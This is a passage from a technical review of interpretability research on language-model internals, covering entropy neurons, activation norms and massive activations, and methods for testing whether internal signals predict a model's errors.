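They then tested what the neurons do when a prompt contradicts the model's knowledge, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy", give the answer it learned in training, or say something else. The table shows how often the type of answer changed when the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with averages, and how this compared with doing the same to 100 random sets of neurons:

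| Model | Answers that changed type | Percentile among random sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 98 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 91 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 99 |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. Replacing these neurons' activations had a larger effect than replacing those of most random sets of neurons, but it changed few answers. The effect also depended heavily on the replacement value. Setting the activations in Llama-3-8B to three standard deviations above average, instead of the average, changed 99.5% of answers.

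These changes are weak evidence for a shared way of controlling confidence. The models always chose their most probable token, and dividing every logit by the same number cannot change which token that is. At least in Llama-3-8B, where RMSNorm adds no constant, the changed answers must come from the neurons' direct effects on particular logits. The experiment did not measure how much of the neurons' effect passed through normalization.

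Fine-tuning appears to leave the set of entropy neurons and their weights mostly unchanged. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Of the ten neurons selected in each base model, eight to ten were also selected after fine-tuning, with very similar weights. The paper concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain why fine-tuning changes confidence. But it compares only weights, and the same neurons could be more or less active after fine-tuning.

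Another weakness is the selection rule, which takes the quarter of neurons with the largest weights and picks the ten with the lowest variance across the logits. This always returns ten neurons, whether or not they affect entropy, and the result for Llama-3-8B suggests it could miss the relevant ones. The fine-tuned models also started from the base models' weights, so the overlap does not show that separate training runs produce the same neurons.

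Models trained from different random starting weights would provide better evidence on whether entropy neurons recur. Gurnee and colleagues had five such copies each of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, with the same architecture and training data within each size. They called a neuron universal if its activations closely tracked those of its best match in the other copies. Only 4.2% of neurons in GPT-2 Small and 1.2% in GPT-2 Medium met this standard. However, they reported their entropy interventions for just one copy of each size, so the experiments do not establish that entropy neurons recur across seeds.

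In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five copies of GPT-2 Small through training and found that universal neurons were highly stable, especially in deeper layers. Entropy neurons are in the last layers, so it is plausible that they recur, but the result concerns universal neurons in general.

There is good causal evidence that neurons can control confidence through the final normalization in several model families, at sizes up to 7 billion parameters. The evidence that different models rely on this mechanism to the same extent is weak, since its share of the neurons' effect ranges from about 30% to 80%. Even if two models share the mechanism, a developer would have to find each model's null space to separate the ignored part of the residual stream from the signal. Stolfo and colleagues studied next-token prediction and left question answering to future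 work, so they have not shown that the size of the ignored part predicts wrong answers.

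## Activation magnitude: measuring it and what it predicts

Entropy neurons can lower a model's confidence by increasing the norm of the residual stream, but a stronger signal also increases it. Researchers have nevertheless used the norms of internal vectors as a sign of how familiar an input is or how intensely a model is reasoning. Their results depend on which vector they measure, at which layer and for which token.

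### Choosing a vector and a measure

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Vector | Residual stream after a layer, attention output, MLP output |
| Stage | Before or after normalization |
| Measure | L2 norm, L1 norm, largest coordinate |
| Layer | One layer, a range of layers, the ratio of last to first |
| Token | Last token of the prompt, the answer's tokens, all tokens |

An attention or MLP output of a given norm makes a smaller relative contribution to the residual stream when the stream's norm is larger.

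Different measures of size can also rank the same vectors differently. The vectors (5, 0, 0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) both have an L2 norm of 5, but the second has the larger L1 norm (10 versus 5) and the first has the larger maximum coordinate (5 versus 2.5).

Researchers have to measure an activation's magnitude before normalization, because normalization removes it. Without the learned scale γ, RMSNorm would give every vector with 4,096 entries a length of 64, the square root of 4,096. With γ, the length varies, but it depends only on the vector's direction. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's normalized vector was much longer than those of other tokens, because a larger share of it lay in coordinates with a large γ. Some software returns the last layer's hidden state only after the final normalization,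 so developers should check whether the state they have is normalized.

### Why norms grow with depth

If a layer adds an update f to the stream r, the new squared norm is

‖r + f‖² = ‖r‖² + 2⟨r, f⟩ + ‖f‖²

where ⟨r, f⟩ is the dot product. Adding an update of length 3 to a stream of length 4 gives a length of 7 if they point the same way, 5 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they point in opposite directions. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) concludes that the norm tends to grow unless the updates consistently oppose the stream.

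*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the average norm in LLaMA-3.2-1B rises from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. The model has only 16 layers, so the numbering may count attention and MLP steps separately. A norm of 100 would be about eleven times the average at layer 0 and about a ninth of the average at layer 31, so raw norms from different depths are not comparable.

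As the residual stream grows, an update of a given size also changes its direction less. A perpendicular update of length 3 turns a stream of length 4 by 37 degrees, but turns one of length 40 by only 4 degrees. Attention and MLP steps work on normalized copies of the stream, so an update affects later layers through this change in direction. Tokens with unusually long vectors are therefore harder for later layers to change.

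The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) avoids this growth by dividing the stream by the square root of the number of updates it contains. Without this division, 64 perpendicular updates of equal length would add up to a vector eight times as long as each of them, but the division keeps the total about as long as a single update.

### Massive activations

A few tokens have norms far above the usual range for their layer. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual definition of a massive activation as a hidden-state coordinate that exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. Massive activations occur in a few fixed coordinates and on particular tokens, usually the first token or delimiters such as periods and newlines.

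*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in six model families, massive activations appear in early layers, stay roughly constant through the middle of the network and disappear in the last layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced this pattern to particular layers. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the second layer's MLP adds the extreme values, the residual stream carries them forward, and the 31st layer's MLP cancels them by adding nearly opposite values. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, massive activations appear in the seventh layer and disappear in the last two.

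Massive activations can emerge across more than one layer. Sun and colleagues found two contributing layers in Qwen2.5-7B, and *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* describes a gradual build-up in Phi-2 and OPT. These are exceptions to Shi and colleagues' conclusion that massive activations always emerge in a single layer.

In Llama and Qwen models, the MLP can produce such large values because it multiplies two projections of the same input. For the affected coordinates, the output is roughly proportional to the square of the input's alignment with one direction, so a token with an alignment of 0.9 gets about 81 times as much output as one with 0.1. The first token aligns with this direction regardless of the text because it can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it the same way in every prompt. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98% of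 the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first.

Normalization connects massive activations to attention sinks. When a few fixed coordinates dominate a vector, dividing by its length makes the other coordinates almost zero, so all tokens with massive activations end up with nearly the same normalized vector and key. An attention head can then learn queries that match this key, which lets it reliably direct attention it doesn't need elsewhere to these tokens.

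Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, tested this connection by fixing the three most extreme coordinates of the residual stream at ordinary values throughout the network. In Llama-3-8B, where these are coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062, average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, and average attention entropy rose from 1.37 to 3.84 nats. Three coordinates can thus largely determine a model's attention entropy. The same intervention barely changed attention to the first token in GPT-2 and slightly increased it in Pythia-410m. The test used only eight text sequences.

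Sun and colleagues showed that sinks can also form without massive activations. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and changed one design or training choice at a time. The sink ratio measures how common sinks are, and lower perplexity means better predictions:

| Model | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization of each layer's outputs | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
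| Dynamic Tanh instead of normalization | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| No penalty on large weights | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Twice as much training text | 1,848 | 63.3% | 9.5 |

The largest activation varied by a factor of 80 while perplexity stayed between 9.5 and 10.4. Its size therefore depends mostly on how developers built and trained the model, and is a weak indicator of how well the model predicts text.

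### Keeping massive activations out of an average

When a researcher averages the norm over all tokens in a text, one token with a very large norm can make a shorter text appear to have much larger activations. In the baseline model above, a token with a coordinate of 3,818 has a norm of at least 3,818. If the other tokens have norms of 50, the average is 238 for a 20-token text and 88 for a 100-token text, although the texts differ only in length.

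A single coordinate can dominate a token's norm in the same way. If the token's other coordinates have a combined norm of 50, doubling them raises the total norm by less than 0.03%. Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, the first token's hidden state stayed nearly constant across inputs once the massive activation had formed, so including it adds almost no information about the question.

Several remedies are available:

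1. Exclude the first token and any other position with a massive activation. Using only the answer's tokens removes the first token but can leave periods and newlines.
2. Use the median over tokens instead of the mean. In the example, it is 50 for both texts.
3. Leave out the affected coordinates, which are usually few and fixed for each model.
4. Measure each layer's update instead of the whole stream. Sun and colleagues found that updates in the middle layers were typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations in the same coordinates.
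5. Standardize within each layer by subtracting the median for comparable tokens and dividing by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

Standardizing activation norms within each layer can reverse which of two norms ranks higher. A norm of 120 is two ranges above the median in a layer with a median of 100 and a range of 10, while a norm of 1,000 is only half a range above the median in a layer with a median of 900 and a range of 200.

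### Large norms as a sign of familiar images

Researchers have treated a large feature norm in image classifiers as a sign that the input is familiar. A classifier multiplies its final feature vector by weights for each class to get the logits, so doubling the vector doubles every gap between them. When the correct class already has the largest logit, wider gaps lower the training loss. Training therefore increases the feature norms of training images, and unfamiliar images tend to have smaller ones. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses this difference to detect unfamiliar images, and GradNorm includes the same norm as one of its two factors.

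The rule has exceptions. *Block Selection Method* notes that unrecognizable or adversarial images can also activate a network strongly, and *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports feature norms that violate the rule's basic assumption.

The explanation also doesn't carry over directly to language models, because the final normalization means training cannot lower the loss just by making the last residual vector longer. If familiarity does affect the norm in a language model, it must do so in some other way.

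### Large norms as a sign of reasoning

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, propose a different interpretation for language models, in which a larger norm in the late layers indicates more intense reasoning. To identify reasoning inside the model, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of thousands:

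h ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is a feature's direction and zᵢ, which is never negative, is its activation. The researchers had each model answer questions both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In every layer, they selected the features whose average activation rose most with reasoning.

Their theorem relates these features to the norm in three steps:

1. **Write the norm in terms of features.** If the features are perpendicular, have length 1 and reproduce the hidden state accurately, then ‖h‖² ≈ Σ zᵢ².
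2. **Separate the reasoning.** Assume that the average hidden state is a base vector when the model answers directly, and the same base plus a reasoning vector when it reasons. If the two parts are perpendicular, the difference between the squared norms, Δ, is the squared length of the reasoning vector.
3. **Bound the activations.** If k reasoning features are active, the sum of their activations lies between √Δ and √k × √Δ.

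For example, if the base has length 4 and the reasoning vector has length 3, the norm rises from 4 to 5. Then Δ is 25 − 16 = 9, and the activations of four reasoning features sum to between 3 and 6.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the reasoning vector is perpendicular to the base. If the angle between them in the example were 120 degrees, the norm would fall from 4 to 3.6 when the model reasoned. Zhang and colleagues checked the assumption in Qwen3-4B and Llama3-8B. The cosine between the two parts averaged 0.057 over the last quarter of the layers, which is close to perpendicular. It was 0.314 in layer 5, so the assumption fits late layers better than early ones.

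The accuracy of the autoencoder is a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues report lengths of about 186 for the base vector and 117 for the reasoning vector, which imply that reasoning raises the norm from 186 to about 225 and that Δ is about 16,100. The average reconstruction error was 8.7%. If this is a percentage of the hidden state's length, the theorem's error allowance is about 16,800, which exceeds Δ, so the theorem no longer guarantees any increase in reasoning activations. The allowance is a worst case and the relationship could still hold, but it would have to be supported by measurements.

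The theorem is also about the norm of an average vector, while the proposed signal is the norm at individual tokens. The token states (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have a norm of 5, but their average, (3, 0), has a norm of 3.

In the Qwen3 models, the norm and the reasoning features' activations both rose sharply in roughly the last quarter of the layers. Their correlation across the layers of four models was 0.84 to 0.88, but many quantities grow with depth and can correlate for that reason alone. Comparisons within a layer are more informative. In layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, norms were consistently higher when the model reasoned than when it answered directly, and the tokens with the highest norms in late layers included "if", "then" and "but". The norm also correlated with output entropy in all four models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a token can have a large norm for reasons unrelated to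 their reasoning features.

### Shrinking the largest hidden states

To test whether high-norm states matter for reasoning, Zhang and colleagues shrank them to a tenth of their norm in the last quarter of the layers. They counted a state as high-norm if its norm exceeded the 75th percentile for its layer by more than a set multiple of the interquartile range. For example, if the 25th and 75th percentiles were 90 and 110 and the multiple was 1.5, the cutoff would be 140. As a control, they shrank the same proportion of randomly chosen states.

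The table shows accuracy, in percent, with 1% of states shrunk. AIME is a mathematics competition and GPQA contains difficult science questions. The Llama model is a version trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and question set | Unchanged | Random states shrunk | High-norm states shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, AIME | 66.3 | 43.3 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA | 58.8 | 46.8 | 11.4 |
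| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 96.1 | 90.3 | 86.1 |
| Llama 8B, AIME | 36.7 | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| Llama 8B, GPQA | 50.5 | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 88.3 | 86.1 | 84.9 |

Shrinking high-norm states did more harm in every row, though the difference was small for Llama 8B. Some other published figures look wrong. For instance, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B have identical MMLU-Pro scores at three rates of high-norm suppression.

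The experiment shows that these states matter, but not that they matter specifically for reasoning. Massive activations could also explain the result. In Qwen3-8B they persist into the last two layers, within the range that the researchers modified, and the published algorithm applies its cutoff to all tokens. The algorithm could therefore have removed the massive activations that support attention sinks, while the random control would rarely have affected them. When Li removed massive activations from three models, their average loss on ordinary text rose from 3.2–3.8 to 8.3–14.1. Repeating the suppression test with the first token and delimiters exempted would show how much of the damage came from suppressing activations at those tokens.

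### Choosing answers by their norms

Zhang and colleagues also used norms to choose between several answers to the same question. Their method selects the answer with the highest score, based on norms in the middle and late layers. If the score were unrelated to correctness, accuracy would stay at the average for all answers. The results for Qwen3-4B, in percent, were:

| Question set | Average accuracy | Highest score chosen |
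|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.9 | 71.4 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 28.8 | 26.8 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 68.2 | 67.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 44.3 |

Answers with higher scores were more often correct on the reasoning tasks and less often correct on NQ-Open and TruthfulQA. The gain on AIME is only two of 30 questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning can be harmful when a question only requires recalling a fact. The Llama 8B model also did worse on NQ-Open, but slightly better on TruthfulQA.

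The paper describes the score in several ways. One version adds up norms over all tokens, which favors longer answers. Another counts peaks in the norm and divides by the number of tokens. The two versions gave similar results in most tests, so answer length probably does not explain all of the gains.

A high activation norm can indicate a harder question, which the model is more likely to get wrong, but also the better of two attempts at the same question. In Qwen3-8B, the total norm was two to three times as high on AIME and GPQA as on GSM8K, largely because the model wrote longer solutions. The ratio of the last layer's norm to the first layer's, which depends less on length, was also highest on these two difficult sets. An AUROC computed over many questions with one answer each mainly reflects differences between questions, so it would not show which attempt at a given question to choose.

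A fixed cutoff for the norm also failed to carry over between tasks. Another of Zhang and colleagues' methods runs a layer again whenever the norm peaks. This method raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70% with a cutoff adjusted to each response, but lowered it to 23% with a cutoff fixed at the average norm on MMLU-Pro.

### Sparser vectors and more features

Vectors with the same norm can differ greatly in how concentrated they are in a few coordinates. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures this with Top-k Energy, the share of a vector's squared norm that comes from its largest k% of coordinates. For (3, 1, 1, 1), the largest 25% is the single coordinate 3, which contributes 9/12, or 75%. Multiplying the vector by ten leaves this share unchanged, so the measure doesn't depend on the norm.

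Jin and colleagues found that harder inputs gave sparser vectors at the last layer and last token of the prompt. They varied difficulty in four ways:

- **Harder problems.** In Qwen2.5-7B, sparsity rose steadily over the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, with correlations above 0.89 in size.
- **More answer choices.** Adding five or ten plausible wrong options to multiple-choice questions increased sparsity in Qwen2.5-3B.
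- **Conflicting information.** When a passage contradicted what Qwen2.5-3B had learned, the top 10% of coordinates contained about 5 percentage points more of the squared length.
- **Longer contexts.** Sparsity increased as the context grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, and the difference appeared only in the final layers.

These are trends over whole datasets, and Jin and colleagues note that the effect may not be visible for individual questions. More answer choices and longer contexts also lengthen the prompt, so length could contribute to those two results. Length is less likely to explain the result for conflicting passages, where mainly the content changed.

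Jin and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity. When they trained a small transformer on an artificial set of facts and rules, its hidden states first became more concentrated, then spread out again as the model mastered the material. Hidden states for unfamiliar inputs may remain sparse because this second phase is incomplete for them.

In contrast, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, found that unfamiliar inputs activate more features. They trained a small GPT-2 model on simple stories without typos, then gave it text with typos. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more distinct sparse autoencoder features activated at layer 6 over the whole text. Typos also increased the number of features at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. That model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words had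 typos.

A sparser vector and a larger number of features are compatible because features are not coordinates. Take two perpendicular features of length 1, (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½):

| Active features | Vector | Norm | Share in the top half of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 1.00 | 50% |
| Both | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 100% |

Activating the second feature makes the vector longer and sparser. If the features partly cancelled, activating more of them could shorten the vector, so neither sparsity nor the number of active features determines the norm.

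The two studies also count over different stretches of text. Suresh and colleagues counted the distinct features active across a whole sequence. If three tokens all activate features A and B, the count is two. If the first token activates A and B, the second C and D, and the third E and F, the count is six, although each token has two active features in both cases. Typos could therefore raise the count without changing the sparsity of any single token's vector.

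Finally, the inputs were unfamiliar in different ways. A math problem can be hard even when all its words are ordinary, and typos can make a simple sentence look unfamiliar. The count from a middle layer may reflect how hard it is for the model to recognize the words, and sparsity at the last layer may reflect how well the model has learned to answer that type of question. Testing this would require measuring both on the same inputs.

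### Interpreting a high norm in one model

Suppose a developer excludes massive activations, compares a token with similar ones in the same late layer of Qwen3-8B, and finds that its norm is high. The developer can say that the hidden state is unusually large for that layer, and that such states are more common when this model reasons step by step than when it answers directly. To call the norm a sign of uncertainty, the developer would also need graded answers from the same model on the same kind of task. Zhang and colleagues caution that their methods measure how intensely a model deliberates, not whether its answer is factually correct.

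## Testing a signal within one model

With graded answers from a model, a developer can test what its activation norms, attention entropy or gradient norms indicate. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a target, either the model's output entropy or its errors.
2. Collect answers and label each one correct or incorrect.
3. Measure how well cheap baselines, such as output probabilities and the visible text, predict the same labels.
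4. Check that the signal still helps among answers of equal length and questions of equal difficulty.
5. Apply the fitted rule to a new task without changing it.

A signal has to pass the last step before anyone can expect it to mean the same thing in several models. Changing the task leaves the model's weights, attention heads and massive activations in place, while changing the model replaces all of these and usually changes which questions it gets wrong. In Qwen3-4B, Zhang and colleagues' norm score was higher for correct answers on math but higher for wrong answers on factual questions. The general rule that a high score means a better answer is therefore false for that model, and there is no reason to expect it to hold in a second one. A rule for math alone could still hold in both models, but the developer would have to state the task as part of the rule.

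### Output entropy or errors as the target

Output entropy is the easier target because it needs no grading, but a signal that tracks it closely can still miss confident errors. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder features associated with each target in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave the models four-option questions from MMLU and computed the entropy of the four option probabilities for each question. They labelled the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest entropy uncertain, and left out the rest.

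They then made two comparisons. Uncertain correct answers differ from confident correct ones only in confidence, so features that are more active in the uncertain group accompany uncertainty. Confident wrong answers differ from confident correct ones only in correctness, so features that are more active in the wrong group accompany error. Some features passed both tests:

| Features associated with | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
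|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 |
| Error only | 255 | 3,778 |
| Both | 102 | 934 |

Patel and colleagues tested what the features do by setting each feature's activation to zero at the last token. Removing one uncertainty feature in Llama's last layer lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. In Gemma, the largest drop from removing a single uncertainty feature was 8.7 points. Removing error features one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 0.03 points in Llama and 0.01 in Gemma.

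For the features associated with both, the researchers used half of the questions to pick those whose removal lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. They then removed the selected features together and tested the model on the other half:

| Model | Features removed | Accuracy | Output entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 61.91% | 0.824 |
| | Random | 61.96% | 0.818 |
| | 55 associated with both | 63.01% | 0.205 |
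| Gemma-2-9B | None | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| | Random | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| | 39 associated with both | 67.85% | 0.278 |

The gains in accuracy come to about 77 questions for Llama and 14 for Gemma, out of roughly 7,000. Llama's entropy changed much more, falling from 0.82 to 0.21 nats. If the other three options share the remaining probability equally, this raises the probability of the preferred option from about 75% to about 96%. Llama therefore became far more confident but still answered 37% of the questions incorrectly. Selecting features only for lowering entropy reduced entropy by nearly as much, but accuracy dropped by 10.8 points.

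The evidence for a separate set of error features is weaker. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features at the 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the 255 found in Llama may be chance findings. That would explain why removing them had no effect, and why classifiers trained on them predicted errors at close to chance. The categories also depend on the entropy cutoffs. When the researchers split the questions at the median instead, only 7.5% of Llama's error-only features stayed in that category, and most of the others became associated with both targets.

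Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, shows why the choice of target matters in practice. Three models answered numerical questions about company filings from two question sets, FinQA and TAT-QA. Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. On FinQA, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong. The table gives AUROCs for finding these errors, using the best single output score (a token-probability score or P(True)) and linear probes on the residual stream:

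| Question set and model | Best output score | Probe, before answer | Probe, on answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| FinQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| FinQA, Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3-8B | 0.629 | 0.592 | 0.687 |
| TAT-QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.587 | 0.613 | 0.708 |
| TAT-QA, Gemma-2-9B | 0.593 | 0.640 | 0.684 |

The output scores do badly partly because Wang selected answers that the model always repeats, which tend to have similar, high probabilities. Among the less confident answers, the output scores were much more useful, and on TAT-QA a combination of them beat the probe in all three models. The probe's advantage among confident answers is well established only on FinQA. TAT-QA had just 44 to 74 confident errors per model, and the probe's advantage there could be zero for two of the three models.

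A developer who wants an internal signal to catch errors that output entropy misses should therefore test how well the signal predicts errors, and report the result for confident answers separately. The AUROC over all answers can be high just because the signal detects the same low-confidence errors that output entropy already detects.

### Labeling the answers

Incorrect labels can make a useful signal look weak or a useless one look strong. Srey and colleagues compared three automatic labeling methods with a human annotator on 100 of Qwen3-8B's answers from each of three question sets. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference answer, AlignScore is a model that scores factual consistency, and the judge was a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human:

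| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 85% | 55% | 95% |
| AlignScore | 87% | 60% | 95% |
| Language-model judge | 98% | 94% | 97% |

On SciQ, a set of science questions, ROUGE-L agreed with the human on little more than half of the answers. ROUGE-L measures word overlap, so it fails when a correct answer uses different words from the reference, such as "H₂O" for "water". Probes trained on the judge's labels consistently had the highest AUROC.

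A judge model's labels must also be checked against human labels, and simple agreement is not enough when most answers are correct. On a sample of claims about books, Gemini labeled every claim true, so its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was zero. Srey and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to label claims in longer texts because it agreed better with the human labels on those texts.

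A limit on answer length can also corrupt the labels. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found that 60.6% of a model's answers to GSM8K math problems were marked correct under a 224-token limit. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that reached a readable conclusion were correct, so many of the answers marked wrong under the shorter limit were unfinished solutions. In an earlier set of answers with the 224-token limit, three measures of length predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.687. A signal that grows with length, such as unnormalized attention entropy, would appear to detect errors in such data. Van Dijk's 256-token cap on GSM8K carries the same risk.

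When grading numerical answers, the developer has to decide which differences from the reference to accept. Wang accepted answers within 2% of the reference after allowing for changes of scale, such as 12% for 0.12. About 60% of the correct FinQA answers needed such a conversion. Wang then counted every match that depended on an ambiguous unit as an error and retrained the probes. Among confident FinQA answers, the probes' lead over the best output score was 0.13 to 0.15 before the change and 0.13 to 0.18 after it. Repeating the analysis under a second reasonable grading rule takes little work and shows whether the result depends on the first.

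The prompt affects the signal as well as the answer. Srey and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B multiple-choice questions and asked for only the answer, one sentence of reasoning, or step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning did not lower accuracy, but the probes generally did worst with one sentence of reasoning and only partly recovered with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers suggest that single-sentence explanations add stereotyped wording with little information about correctness. On MATH-500, however, reasoning improved both Gemma's accuracy and the probes' performance. A developer should therefore settle on a prompt before collecting answers, and assume that changing it could alter the signal.

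### Setting a floor with cheap baselines

An AUROC of 0.70 means little if the wording of the questions alone gives 0.68. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe score with two reference points. The floor is the score that simple inputs already allow, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The useful quantity is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

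recovered share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg demonstrates this with small transformers that combine the results of simulated studies, where both reference points, the floor and the ceiling, are known exactly. The probes predicted the studies' total precision, and R² is the share of variance they explained. When the studies became noisier, the data contained less information, and the model used it about as well as before. The recovered share was 78% before the change and 82% after it. R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The fall in R² alone would have suggested that the model no longer represented total precision properly.

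Nobody knows the ceiling for the correctness of answers to ordinary questions, so a developer can only estimate the floor. The developer can get a text-only floor from a classifier that reads the question and answer but not the model's internals. Garg re-examined four well-known claims about what language models represent, including truth, and found that the input text largely explains some of them.

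Wang measured two other floors on financial questions. A probe on a randomly initialized copy of Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.625. Even random weights pass on information about which words a text contains, and a trained probe can use it. A probe on the vectors that enter the first layer, which contain only the identity of each token, reached 0.62 to 0.67. The 0.70 for Llama's confident FinQA answers is only modestly above these figures. The comparison is approximate, because Wang measured the random-weight floor on a pilot set that included unconfident answers.

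Output probabilities are another baseline. In Patel and colleagues' experiments, a classifier using three features from layer 18 of Llama predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787, while output entropy alone reached 0.805. Answering only the 53% of questions that the classifier rated most reliable raised accuracy from 62% to 81%. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option helped much less. Patel and colleagues did not report the same test with output entropy, which might have done at least as well.

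The signal and the baselines should use the same training and test questions. All questions about a given document should go in the same set, because splitting them between training and test lets a probe learn to recognize the document. In Wang's data, splitting them raised AUROC by up to 0.03, as much as many of the reported differences between methods.

### Length and difficulty

Kirin's experiments show how much of an apparent signal can come from question difficulty. They used Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token, and synthetic logic questions that ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe read hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only for answers that contained no conclusion by that point. The fixed cutoff meant that the probe read the same amount of reasoning from every answer.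 It also kept the probe from reading the conclusion itself, a common flaw in tests described as predicting correctness "before the answer". In an earlier version, the text that the probe read already contained the correct conclusion for 56% of the answers.

Token confidence, based on the log-probabilities of those 48 tokens, was the first baseline. For a second set of harder questions, Kirin added six facts about each question, including the length of the prompt, the number of steps in the proof and which option was correct:

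| Questions | Baseline | Baseline AUROC | Gain from hidden states (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set (599) | Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set (1,164) | Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second set (1,164) | Token confidence and question facts | 0.681 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

On the second set, adding facts about the question cut the gain by about two thirds, and the remaining gain could be zero. The probe had been predicting which answers were wrong partly by detecting hard questions.

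A technical error hid this at first. Kirin had compressed the hidden states and the baseline features together, and because there were 24,576 hidden-state values and only a handful of baseline features, the baseline features kept almost no weight. The "combined" probe was effectively a probe on hidden states alone. Compressing only the hidden states and then adding the baseline features fixes the problem. The last row of the table uses this method.

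Adjusting for known facts about a question can miss other things that make it hard. Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question removes all differences in difficulty. On the second set, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for token confidence and the known facts about the question. Some of the signal was therefore about the answer itself.

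The probe's signal may still come from superficial features of the text. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the conclusion came earlier in the incorrect answer than in the correct one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of these pairs but only 52% of the others, so it may mostly have detected that the model was about to state its conclusion early. A simple classifier based on word counts did about as well as the probe on the same 48 tokens. On GSM8K, the probe rated the correct answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs, which is consistent with chance.

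The same comparison works for a single number such as attention entropy. The developer samples several answers to each question, keeps the questions with both correct and incorrect answers, and pairs each correct answer with an incorrect one. The developer then counts how often the incorrect answer has the higher value at the same token position. A signal that predicts errors across questions but scores about 50% on these pairs mostly reflects the question.

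Wang's probes may largely detect which questions the model tends to get wrong. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same for every answer the model might give, so a probe there can use only the question. On confident FinQA answers, such a probe scored 0.70 to 0.73, and using the answer as well added at most 0.04. Most of the probes' advantage over output scores could therefore come from the question alone.

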